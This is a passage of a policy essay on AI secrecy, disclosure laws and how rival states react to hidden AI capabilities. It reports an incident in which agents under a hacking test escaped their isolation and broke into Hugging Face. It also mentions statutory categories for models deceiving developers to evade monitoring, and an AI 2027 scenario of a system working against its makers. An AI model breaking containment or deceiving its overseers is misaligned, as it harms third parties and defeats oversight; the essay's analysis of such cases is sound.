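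Britain's reasoning about Window supports Glasswing's order of events. The British held back a trick that would also work against them until they had protected themselves. American companies and agencies run a lot of old software, so the United States has much to lose if other states acquire a model like Mythos, and defenders benefit from every month they have it first. Patches don't remove the model's ability to find the next flaw. Rivals can only reduce the value of that ability by searching their own software just as thoroughly, which probably requires a comparable model.

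### Published results

OpenAI's October manuscripts and Anthropic's Riemann proof were deliberate displays, and both companies followed something like Holmes's advice. They published what their models had achieved and kept the models to themselves. A proof gives a rival almost nothing to counter, but it does show roughly how capable the model is. That might discourage the rival from trying to match the model or persuade it to try harder. There is no sign that either company chose its results with a foreign government in mind.

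Cryptography is the exception, because publishing a result can destroy the advantage it describes. Suppose an unreleased model found a practical way to break a cipher that governments and banks use. If the developer published the method, everyone would start replacing the cipher. If the developer told only its own government, that government would have something close to Ultra, with the same need for cover stories and temptation to leave its own citizens exposed. A foreign government that can't tell what lies behind the White House's statement on AI companies' cryptographic discoveries would be sensible to change its ciphers anyway, as Dönitz did.

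### Where AI differs from these weapons

Governments owned Ultra and Window, and the F-117's builders had one customer. Churchill's government alone could decide when to use Window. Frontier models belong to companies that need to sell them, and the largest developers work on different schedules. Mahnken thinks only the most senior officials can weigh secrecy against the benefits of disclosure, because engineers, buyers and security staff each want something different. The same disagreements exist inside an AI company, but no one there is responsible for how a disclosure will look in Beijing.

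Private companies can keep secrets. Ernest Herold, who worked at IBM and then at NATO, says in the International Security interview that technology firms tend to prefer openness but adapt quickly once a government is their customer. He also says some companies have refused military work because they disagreed with its purpose. A government that wanted an AI developer to hold back a discovery might face refusals, leaks and resignations that Bletchley Park never faced.

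Civilian use also complicates disclosure. *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms agreements, argues that sharing information is riskier for a state when the technology is woven into its wider military and economy, because proving one thing may expose others. The Air Force can control what an audience sees when it rolls a bomber out of a hangar, but a company proving to Chinese inspectors that it was not automating its research might have to show them its customers' data, its training methods and its contracts with the Pentagon. Montgomery (2020), in *Double or Nothing*, warns that the unchecked spread of technologies with civilian and military uses, including AI, may threaten strategic stability, and disclosure on this scale could speed up that spread.

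AI advantages also lose their value faster. The F-117 was still useful in 1991, eight years after it entered service. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in February 2026, and Mythos 5 replaced it in June. A secret that will be worth little by next year is hardly worth protecting with elaborate cover stories, and the calculation above suggests that its owner should use it freely. That could mean releasing it, as developers usually do, or attacking with it sooner than a state with a more durable weapon would. By Mahnken's last test, a developer that expects a better model in a few months can also reveal its current one.

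Finally, American company officials put their lead over China at only about six to nine months. On that estimate, hiding a method would keep it from China for about half a year, or possibly not at all if Chinese researchers have already found it and are keeping quiet. Keeping software flaws secret has the same problem, since a rival's model may be finding the same ones. Like Britain and Germany with their foil strips, each country could then leave its own systems unprotected to guard a secret that the other already has.

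## Whether transparency laws inform rivals

Developers choose how much to reveal about most of their work, but American states have begun to require some disclosures. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Foreign analysts can download anything that developers publish under these laws.

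### What the state laws make public

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. They put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois copied most of California's wording. The table compares the text of the statutes, taken from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) (AGORA is an archive of AI laws), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

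| Duty | Who sees the result | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it handles the same ten | As in California, from 2028 |
| Report with each newly deployed model | Public | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable risk summaries |
| Outside audit | Public, after redaction | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
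| Summary of risk from internal use | State officials | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
| Report of a critical safety incident | State officials | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| State's anonymised report on incidents | Legislature and governor | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

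The framework describes the developer's procedures on ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, protects the weights of unreleased models, and decides whether to use a model extensively in-house. A reader therefore learns how the company would handle a powerful unreleased model, but not whether it has one.

The report on each model deals more with capability. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The laws limit catastrophic risk to three dangers: expert help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without human supervision, and escape from its developer's control. They don't list automated AI research, the ability a rival would most want to measure. They also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, so a developer need not assess the risk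 that an American agency might use its model to attack a foreign network.

A developer may redact any of these documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or American national security. It must keep the full text for five years and explain the kind of redaction and the reason for it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. If a company redacted a passage on hacking for national security reasons, foreign readers could therefore learn from its explanation that it had done so.

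### Why unreleased models mostly escape

A developer must publish its report on a model when it deploys the model, and all three laws define deploying as making the model available to a third party. A company could use a model internally for years without having to publish a report on it. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment either, and Illinois also exempts access given mainly for research.

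Claude Mythos Preview shows how much can depend on this wording. Anthropic had "early access customers" testing the model before it published the system card. SB 53 required a report straight away if those customers were mainly using the model for their own work. If they were mainly evaluating it, no report was due until Anthropic gave the model to partners for their own use. Anthropic described the arrangement as testing, which would make it exempt.

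The definition also gives developers that want to avoid publicity one more reason not to share a model with defenders. Lending the model to a dozen companies triggers a public report, while keeping it in-house does not. The effect is probably small because the largest developers already publish system cards voluntarily.

California's legislators originally planned to make developers publish risk assessments of their internal use of models. This requirement was still in the bill in late August, according to an outline in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), which analyses the bill as amended on 5 September, shows that legislators replaced it with a requirement to send confidential summaries to the state's emergency office. They also dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030.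 If the earlier text had survived, Beijing could have read regular risk assessments of American models that nobody outside their developers could use.

### What state officials learn in confidence

The confidential summaries contain little information. A developer must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that made no assessment has nothing to report. The laws don't require developers to name the models or describe what they can do. Kwon and Casper note that officials in California and New York don't get the underlying test data.

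Even so, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to sending the summaries at all, warning that the emergency office would have to guard them against "cybercriminals, foreign adversaries, or bad actors". They cited the governor's expert working group, but the passage they quoted advises care in disclosing concrete vulnerabilities, which a confidential risk summary does not have to include.

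Their practical worry is more convincing. Five large developers filing quarterly in three states would produce 60 summaries a year, and a foreign service would only have to break into the least careful agency. Legislative analysts estimated California's running costs at perhaps the low millions of dollars a year. That won't pay for much protection against a major intelligence service, so the best defence is that the files may contain little worth stealing.

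The summaries of internal use may not reach Washington either. New York's law expressly lets its officials share them with other government bodies, but the equivalent clauses in California and Illinois mention only incident reports. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, so California may hold information that federal officials would need to honestly reassure a rival.

The rules on incident reports leave a bigger gap. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign state stole an unreleased model and quietly used it for research, none of the three laws would require the developer to report the theft as a critical incident. The OpenAI agent's break-in at Medicare probably wouldn't count either, since it injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. An incident without physical harm or huge losses counts only if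 a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

### The federal proposals

Several federal proposals would change what developers publish, and some would override state laws. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a bill that six House members from both parties introduced on 23 July 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) covers a draft that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports on a third proposal. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covers a narrower House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act.

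| Proposal | What the public would get | What officials would get | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Safety frameworks from large developers | Incident reports, which state attorneys general could also request | In two House committees, July |
| Senate draft | Not settled | Power to block an unsafe release; senators still disagree on who runs the tests | No published text, September |
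| Anthropic's draft bill | Some account of test findings | Evaluators' warnings of imminent catastrophic risk, within 72 hours | Shown privately to lawmakers, October |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | No publication reported | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and incidents, within seven days | Introduced in June |

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. Congress had passed no federal AI law by 16 October, when it was out of session until after the midterm elections, and Amodei published an outline for legislation as late as 30 November.

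The narrow bill would give Washington the most information about frontier models that developers keep internal. It covers dangerous capabilities as well as accidents, and its reported terms do not limit security breaches to those that injure someone. But the Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covers, so it might still leave out those that never reach a customer. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the state laws, with one important addition, a requirement that the very largest developers hire licensed outside verifiers for continuing assessments.

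Anthropic's bill would also let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model, including its internal use, and would bar every other federal agency from ordering a suspension. A rival might find that slightly reassuring, since a civilian department and a court would hold the power to halt a model, rather than the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both the bill and the Senate draft would override some state laws, including California's, so either could replace California's public documents with something more useful to Beijing or something less useful.

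### What a foreign analyst would learn

The state laws give a foreign reader mostly procedure, with a few useful exceptions.

| Public item | About capability | About method | About security weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Which abilities the company considers dangerous | How it tests and approves models, but not how it trains them | General practices, with more detail in New York |
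| Report on a deployed model | Whether tests found signs of the three dangers | Intended uses and the role of outside testers | Perhaps which safeguards it relies on |
| Illinois audit | Almost nothing | How its internal controls work | Where it broke its own rules, and who audited it |
| State incident report | How often models deceive their developers, without names | Nothing | Broad types of failure |
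| Illinois list of registered developers | That a newcomer has begun a very large training run | Nothing | Nothing |

Most of this information is already available. All three laws let a system card serve as the report on a deployed model if it contains the required information, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out for California. Anthropic told California's legislators that the bill would formalise what it and many competitors already did. Anthropic's Mythos card also gave the date when staff began using the model and described the review the company held beforehand, neither of which SB 53 requires.

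The laws mainly stop companies from publishing less in future. Anthropic argued that without SB 53, competition would give developers growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Under the law, a foreign analyst who might otherwise have learned less each year as models improved can expect some minimum of information about every deployed frontier model.

Revisions to frameworks can also reveal information. A large developer must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. If a company added a threshold for a new danger, an analyst would wonder whether an unreleased model was approaching it. The company might equally be following a new industry standard, but the analyst could compare the date and official explanation with the company's hiring, construction and published results.

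### The case that these laws are a gift to rivals

A critic of the laws could argue that a foreign intelligence service could combine individually harmless documents on several companies' thresholds, test results and security practices to work out which developer was ahead and which was careless. Illinois makes this easier by requiring machine-readable risk summaries. New York also requires detail on how a company protects unreleased weights, which is the information a thief would most like to have.

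The Illinois audit carries the greatest risk of informing rivals. The auditor's report must list the people who carried out the audit and describe any material departure from the law's requirements, including the duty to follow the company's own framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If it redacted carelessly, a foreign intelligence service would get a list of security lapses and the names of outsiders who had seen the unredacted material. The law allows the developer to remove such details, and the developer probably would, but that would make the published audit less useful to everyone else.

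Defenders of the laws reply that developers have to disclose their safety practices, not how they build their models. The statutes don't require developers to disclose training data, algorithms, the amount of computing power or the size of a model. Knowing that a company tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons doesn't teach anyone to build a better model. If the model is on sale, a rival can learn far more by buying access, testing it and training its own models on the outputs.

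This reply is good for models that anyone can buy but much weaker for models that only selected partners can use. Foreign analysts can't test those, so the developer's report may be their best source. If it showed that a restricted model can carry out cyberattacks, a rival would learn which ability to pursue and that somebody has achieved it. Beijing pushed domestic companies to match Mythos after Anthropic described the model publicly. That disclosure went beyond what the law required, so it doesn't show that SB 53 caused the push, but it does suggest that news of an ability can matter to a rival even without details of how to build it.

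### Whether the documents would calm anyone

Supporters of openness can argue that routine reports make a country's progress less frightening. A rival that reads comparable reports every few months can see gradual change and may not mistake each rumour for a breakthrough. The laws also punish false statements about catastrophic risk.

A rival has good reasons to discount the reports that transparency laws require, since American companies write them and American officials enforce the rules. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered large developer's annual revenue, and the law exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Beijing might also assume that Washington would ask a company to lie or to redact information on national security grounds.

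State enforcement helps a little. California's attorney general does not work for the president, so a federal order to deceive a rival might have to survive a state investigation. Illinois's auditors could help more because they will see unredacted material, and the law forbids a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, or from tying the auditor's payment to the result. But they check whether the company followed the rules, not whether its strongest model gives it a decisive lead.

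The reports' limited coverage is a more serious problem than possible dishonesty. In the worked model, a reassuring report calms a suspicious rival only if a leader with a decisive lead would often be unable to issue it. But a developer with a decisive unreleased model could almost always truthfully publish the same framework and product reports as a developer without one. A rival that believed the reports would therefore still learn almost nothing about a hidden lead.

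California's abandoned provision would have done better on this test. Suppose public assessments had covered internal models, and a developer with a decisive model could have disguised it 40 per cent of the time. A reassuring assessment would then have lowered the rival's estimate of the chance that such a model existed from 20 to about 9 per cent, just below its threshold for attack. But if the developer had a decisive model, there was a 60 per cent chance that the assessment would have revealed it and given the rival a reason to attack. Transparency about internal models calms a rival only when there is little to fear. A government that expects its companies to pull far ahead may therefore not want it.

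### When only one country discloses

China has no published equivalent of these frameworks, and its main filing rule exempts models that companies don't offer to the mainland public, so an American critic could fairly call the state laws one-sided. But the laws don't mention nationality. A Chinese company that offered a large enough model in New York would fall under the RAISE Act, which counts releasing a model's weights for others to copy as deploying it. A state attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American assets, so compliance might be voluntary in practice.

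The trade groups also complained that SB 53 puts its full duties only on companies with large revenues, and they cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that small companies can build influential models. Such a company might have to publish only basic facts like a model's release date, languages and intended uses, or nothing if it had trained the model with less than 10²⁶ operations.

China has so far revealed more about its released models than any American framework does, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best ones. American researchers can run those models and test them for almost anything. Beijing can't do the same with a closed American model and has to rely more on what the developer says. If China limits foreign access to its strongest models, as officials discussed last summer, American state laws would look much more generous by comparison.

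One-sided disclosure can benefit the leader. Pressure for preventive action comes from the state that fears domination, so calming that state helps the leader even if it gets nothing in return. But disclosure does put the leader at a disadvantage if it underestimates the rival. If Chinese developers had secretly matched a restricted American model, for example, they would learn from the American report that they had caught up, while American officials would still believe they were ahead. The race models leave out one-sided secrecy, so they can't show whether this would be safer than neither side knowing the other's progress.

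The redaction clause lets the leader reduce its disclosures without changing the law. If relations worsened, American developers could cite national security more often and publish shorter documents. A foreign analyst would notice and might reasonably suspect a breakthrough. Consistently modest disclosure would alarm rivals less than generous disclosure that suddenly stopped.

### Whether foreign analysts read the documents

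There is no public evidence that foreign intelligence analysts use the documents these laws require. The closest thing to evidence is the September essay in which Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named two American models. But Chen didn't need SB 53 to learn about either model, and he could have relied on news reports.

People abroad very likely read these disclosures, since they are free and often in plain English. Intelligence agencies rarely reveal their sources, so their silence is weak evidence that they don't use them. California's law has applied for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. All three let a developer report on a deployed model with the system card it would have published anyway, so even a Chinese report that quoted an American system card wouldn't show that Beijing had learned anything new because of the law. A foreign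 assessment citing something that companies publish only because a statute requires it, such as an Illinois audit, would be better evidence, but the first of those audits is not due until 2028.

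## What followed when hidden capability came to light

Critics of concealment worry that a rival suddenly learning of a hidden capability would have little time to judge it and might act hastily to stop whatever came next. Three surprises since the start of 2025 show how governments have reacted, though none revealed a decisive lead.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Mythos Preview | Attack on Hugging Face |
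|---|---|---|---|
| When outsiders learned | 20 January 2025 | 26 March 2026 (leak) and 7 April (announcement) | 16 July 2026 (the attack) and 26 August (detailed reports) |
| How long it was hidden | Briefly, since a preview came out in November 2024 | 42 days from staff use to announcement | Unclear |
| Who was surprised | Officials in Washington | Foreign bank regulators and most banks | Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself |
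| What governments did | Held hearings and wrote an AI action plan | Warned banks, set up a voluntary review, suspended the successor models | A US senator opened an investigation |

### The Mythos announcement

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April surprised fewer people than the alarm afterwards suggests. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, and that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. The same day, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of large American banks about the model at a meeting in Washington, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). They had almost certainly been briefed earlier, given how quickly they acted.

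Foreign regulators seem to have had less warning. On 14 April Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, described waking up to find that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026)). He thought he had found out the previous Friday, three days after the announcement and fifteen days after the leak in Fortune.

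Canada's finance ministry and central bank met bank executives on 10 April. The Bank of England put Anthropic's Mythos model on the agenda of two groups that include Britain's Treasury and its cyber security agency (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic's Mythos With Banks*, 2026). European Central Bank supervisors prepared to ask banks how ready they were (Insurance Journal, *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic's New AI Model*, 2026). These regulators focused on the banks they supervise, not on Anthropic.

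Later that month a group that the Bank of England co-chairs declared the British financial sector prepared (Reuters' *UK financial sector prepared for Mythos and others, says BoE co-chaired group*). It's hard to judge that claim, since few banks could try the model. On 20 April JPMorgan was still the only bank with confirmed access, according to Reuters' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (2026).

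Chinese commentators mostly believed Anthropic's claims, and ChinaTalk, which translated several reactions in April, found few who loudly doubted them. Founder Park, a Chinese outlet for entrepreneurs, predicted that once developers stopped selling their best models, weaker labs would struggle even to find out how those models worked. Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC complained that Chinese companies were excluded from Project Glasswing. Those companies would have to find the flaws in their own systems without help, though they use much of the same open-source software.

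The complaint is fair but overstated, because Chinese users can also install fixes to open-source software. Anthropic said that developers had already fixed the flaws it described in three widely used open-source projects, OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux.

For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document that cannot be reversed to recover the text. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written the document by April. This is a rare example of a developer proving something about a hidden capability without revealing the details. However, outsiders cannot check the proof until the document is released, and it shows what Anthropic knew, not whether a model or a person found the flaw.

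### A senator's account of the classified systems

On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command. Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was arguing for compulsory tests before release, and the remark supported his argument.

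Social media users turned Warner's remark into a story that an AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explains that Warner was describing an internal exercise in which the agency reportedly used Mythos to probe its own networks. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, wrote that taking the remark literally would be a mistake, since the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

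An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a narrower account on 23 June, carried by WSOC-TV as *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

An unnamed government official corrected the alarming claim twelve days after it was made. A Chinese analyst who believed Warner would have concluded that the same model could probably get into Chinese networks just as fast, while one who waited for the official's account would have had much less to report. Analysts planning for the worst case would favour Warner's version, and Washington did little to help anyone rule it out.

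### The June suspension

The most forceful government response to Mythos came from the United States and targeted an American company, Anthropic. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On 12 June it received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to comply.

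According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter didn't explain the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said other public models could do the same.

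That is one side's account of a dispute. According to TechYes, Semafor reported that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but the White House didn't confirm it. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked the administration to reverse the directive, writing that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

The order hurt US allies and, apparently, US intelligence. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, lost access to Mythos. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had lost access too. Fortune (2026) reported that Japan had suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences, and that the founder of the South Korean developer Upstage had said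 his country should become as self-reliant as possible.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. By then OpenAI had agreed to limit its GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted users at first. RANE reports that OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

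The directive may also have made developers more secretive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* suggested in late June that the best American companies might now be wary of revealing their strongest models, for fear of more government intervention. That hadn't obviously happened by August, when OpenAI was advertising mathematical results from Astra, an unreleased model. But OpenAI chose to show proofs, which alarm officials less than break-ins do.

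The voluntary review that President Trump had ordered on 2 June continued in private. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic saw a draft of the framework in late July and sent back edits, according to Politico's account in Fortune (2026). In early August five Democratic senators, including Warner, wrote to the administration asking for details. Even some members of Congress who had followed the episode closely did not know the details of the resulting policy.

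### DeepSeek and the estimate that was right

The Chinese developer DeepSeek caught Washington unprepared in January 2025. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it briefed senior American officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy. Katrina Mulligan, who handles the company's relations with the military and intelligence agencies, later said they had told the officials that OpenAI was four to six months ahead of its competitors. The Washington Times (2025) reports that DeepSeek "burst onto the scene" five months later.

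OpenAI's estimate was therefore about right, but it had wrongly expected another American laboratory to be the one that caught up. Mulligan called the discovery a jarring moment for OpenAI, its competitors and the US government.

DeepSeek had hardly hidden its work. It put a preview of its reasoning model online in November 2024 and published V3, the large model it was built on, in December. When R1 followed on 20 January, anyone could download it. A government can evidently be surprised by progress its rival has been announcing for two months, if its officials aren't paying attention. This should discourage people who expect public reports to keep rivals calm, since officials have to read the reports to be reassured by them.

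The reaction in Washington was anxious but fairly measured. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, told Fox News in *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* that DeepSeek's R1 was comparable to OpenAI's o1, which was about four months old. He estimated that the United States was three to six months ahead. In June 2026 he still thought it was ahead, by six to nine months.

At congressional hearings, Fist argued to the House science committee that DeepSeek's dependence on Nvidia chips gave Washington leverage over the company. Stoyanovich told the committee that "modern-day Sputnik moment" had become a cliché within months, but she thought the phrase described a real shift and called for investment. In July 2025 the administration released an action plan aimed at American dominance in AI. Washington would probably have written a similar plan without DeepSeek, because a congressional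 commission had already recommended a crash programme in 2024.

The case is better evidence about surprise than about preventive pressure, because American officials still believed they were ahead and so had no approaching defeat to prevent. A government that learned it was behind, with no time to recover, might behave quite differently.

Similar but milder episodes followed. In January 2026, OpenAI warned of another "seismic shock" from China, according to The Star's *OpenAI expects another 'seismic shock' from China* (2026). In June, Axios reported that a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, had drawn praise in Silicon Valley for matching an Anthropic model at the kind of work AI agents do. These episodes also involved public releases, and Washington's public response was mostly an argument about how long the US lead would last.

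### How outsiders learned of the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had been hacked. OpenAI's agents had broken into the site between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably done it, according to its technical report on the incident. On 26 August OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published their findings. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

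Outsiders knew about the break-in for several days before anyone could tell them who was behind it, and they learned how the agents had cooperated only five weeks after that. Hugging Face, an American company, had noticed the intruders and had good reason to disclose the break-in, but a foreign ministry in its place might have kept quiet.

The public consequences were domestic. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, Axios reported. No foreign government is publicly known to have threatened the United States over the attack. This may be because an attack on Hugging Face was unlikely to provoke such a threat.

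### Whether a rival tried to stop the leader

Several hostile acts followed these revelations or took place around the same time, but only a rival's attempts to stop the leader count as preventive pressure.

| Act in 2026 | Apparent purpose | What kind of act it was |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing pushes Chinese companies to match Mythos | Close the gap | Ordinary competition |
| China restricts two American rare-earth companies | Answer the Pentagon's blacklisting of Alibaba and BYD | Trade retaliation |
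| Chinese officials draft sanctions on American AI companies | Prepare for an American move against Chinese ones | A conditional threat, made in private |
| Bessent raises the possibility of sanctions on developers that steal intellectual property | Protect the American lead | Pressure from the leader |
| Washington bars foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Keep the models out of foreign hands | Pressure from the leader |

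The draft Chinese sanctions come closest to an attempt to halt American progress. But Anthropic doesn't operate in China, so any penalty would have little commercial effect, as The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* points out. Such an attempt would more plausibly target chips, power supplies or the developers' networks.

The Mythos announcement was a reasonable opportunity for such an attempt. In it, Anthropic described a model that could break into software better than nearly all human experts, and wrote that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". A reader in Beijing could have found both the capability and the ambition alarming. Yet four months later, Bloomberg's sources said China planned no immediate action against any American developer.

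This is evidence against the strongest version of the sudden-revelation fear, in which any alarming discovery brings on a crisis, but it is weaker evidence against a moderate version. If each such revelation had a one-in-five chance of provoking a preventive act, Mythos and Hugging Face would still both pass without one 64 per cent of the time. Even if the chance were one in two, both would do so a quarter of the time.

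Some preventive pressure might also go unreported, since a developer that discovered sabotage might not tell anyone. If a group linked to China did get access to Mythos, the public evidence wouldn't show whether it wanted to copy the model, study it or interfere with it.

These cases also may not carry over to a larger secret. Beijing could realistically hope to match Mythos within months, and trying to do so was less dangerous than attacking. The fear is about a rival discovering a lead it can no longer close, and that hasn't happened yet.

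### What models and games add

Formal models can describe revelations that haven't happened. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a December 2024 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu examine when a state should reveal a secret weapon during a crisis. In their model, an aggressor and a defender compete for something neither will share, and each has only a rough idea of the other's strength. Revealing a weapon changes the opponent's estimate of how a war would go.

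They find three situations in which this makes sense:

- **A state is much stronger than its opponent realises.** Showing a new weapon can then replace a more dangerous display of force, provided the opponent notices the weapon and understands what it means.
- **The two sides are evenly matched, but one is gambling.** Its leaders may be trying to avoid a loss at home, for example. A new weapon reminds them of the risk and buys time to negotiate.
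- **A state looks weak because its forces have done badly in some other war.** It reveals something new to repair its reputation. The study expects Russia to do this more than the United States in the coming years.

In the first situation, a government that was far ahead in AI could benefit from showing a capability, and could expect its rival to back down over, say, Taiwan. But this model assumes the rival wants something and will give it up when the odds look bad. If the rival instead fears the growth of the leader's AI, a demonstration may give it more reason to fight now, before the odds get worse. Revealing the capability can correct the rival's ignorance, but it cannot solve Fearon's commitment problem, which matters more here.

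Jensen and colleagues warn that officials tend to inflate threats and plan for the worst, and that revealing a weapon under those conditions could set off an escalation or give the adversary time to prepare a countermeasure. They also argue that formal models help because states hide and exaggerate their strength, which makes the historical record patchy. That's true, but a model's results depend on its assumptions, and they designed this one around deliberate displays, so we can learn little from it about a leak, a whistleblower or an agent that breaks out of a test.

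In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, China steals the weights of an American model early in 2027. The American president orders cyberattacks on the leading Chinese developer, but they do little damage. In October a whistleblower gives the New York Times a memo suggesting that an unreleased American system is working against its makers. America's allies realise they have been shown only obsolete models, and European leaders, joined by Russia and China, demand a pause. The scenario then has two endings, depending on whether the American project slows down.

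In that sequence, the leader commits the sabotage in response to a theft, while the exposure of the hidden model leads to summits. That order of events is plausible, and the June suspension was a small real example of allies discovering how little say they had. But the scenario is evidence only of what a group of informed forecasters found believable in April 2025. They could have written a Chinese strike into the October chapter without contradicting anything earlier in the story.

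In tabletop exercises, several people make the decisions, so no single writer controls what happens. The *AI 2027* team drew on about 25 of them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) covers 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies. Its facilitators' impressions were that races became unstable, international agreements formed and then came under strain, and unexpected crises changed the course of play. They did not run the same crisis with both a hidden and a visible lead, so the games can't show what difference concealment made.

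Players also know the game is about dangerous AI, and they hear of a breakthrough as soon as a facilitator announces it. Real officials have other work. Bailey seems to have taken three days to hear about Mythos Preview, and many people in Washington were still unprepared for DeepSeek's reasoning model two months after anyone could have tried its preview.
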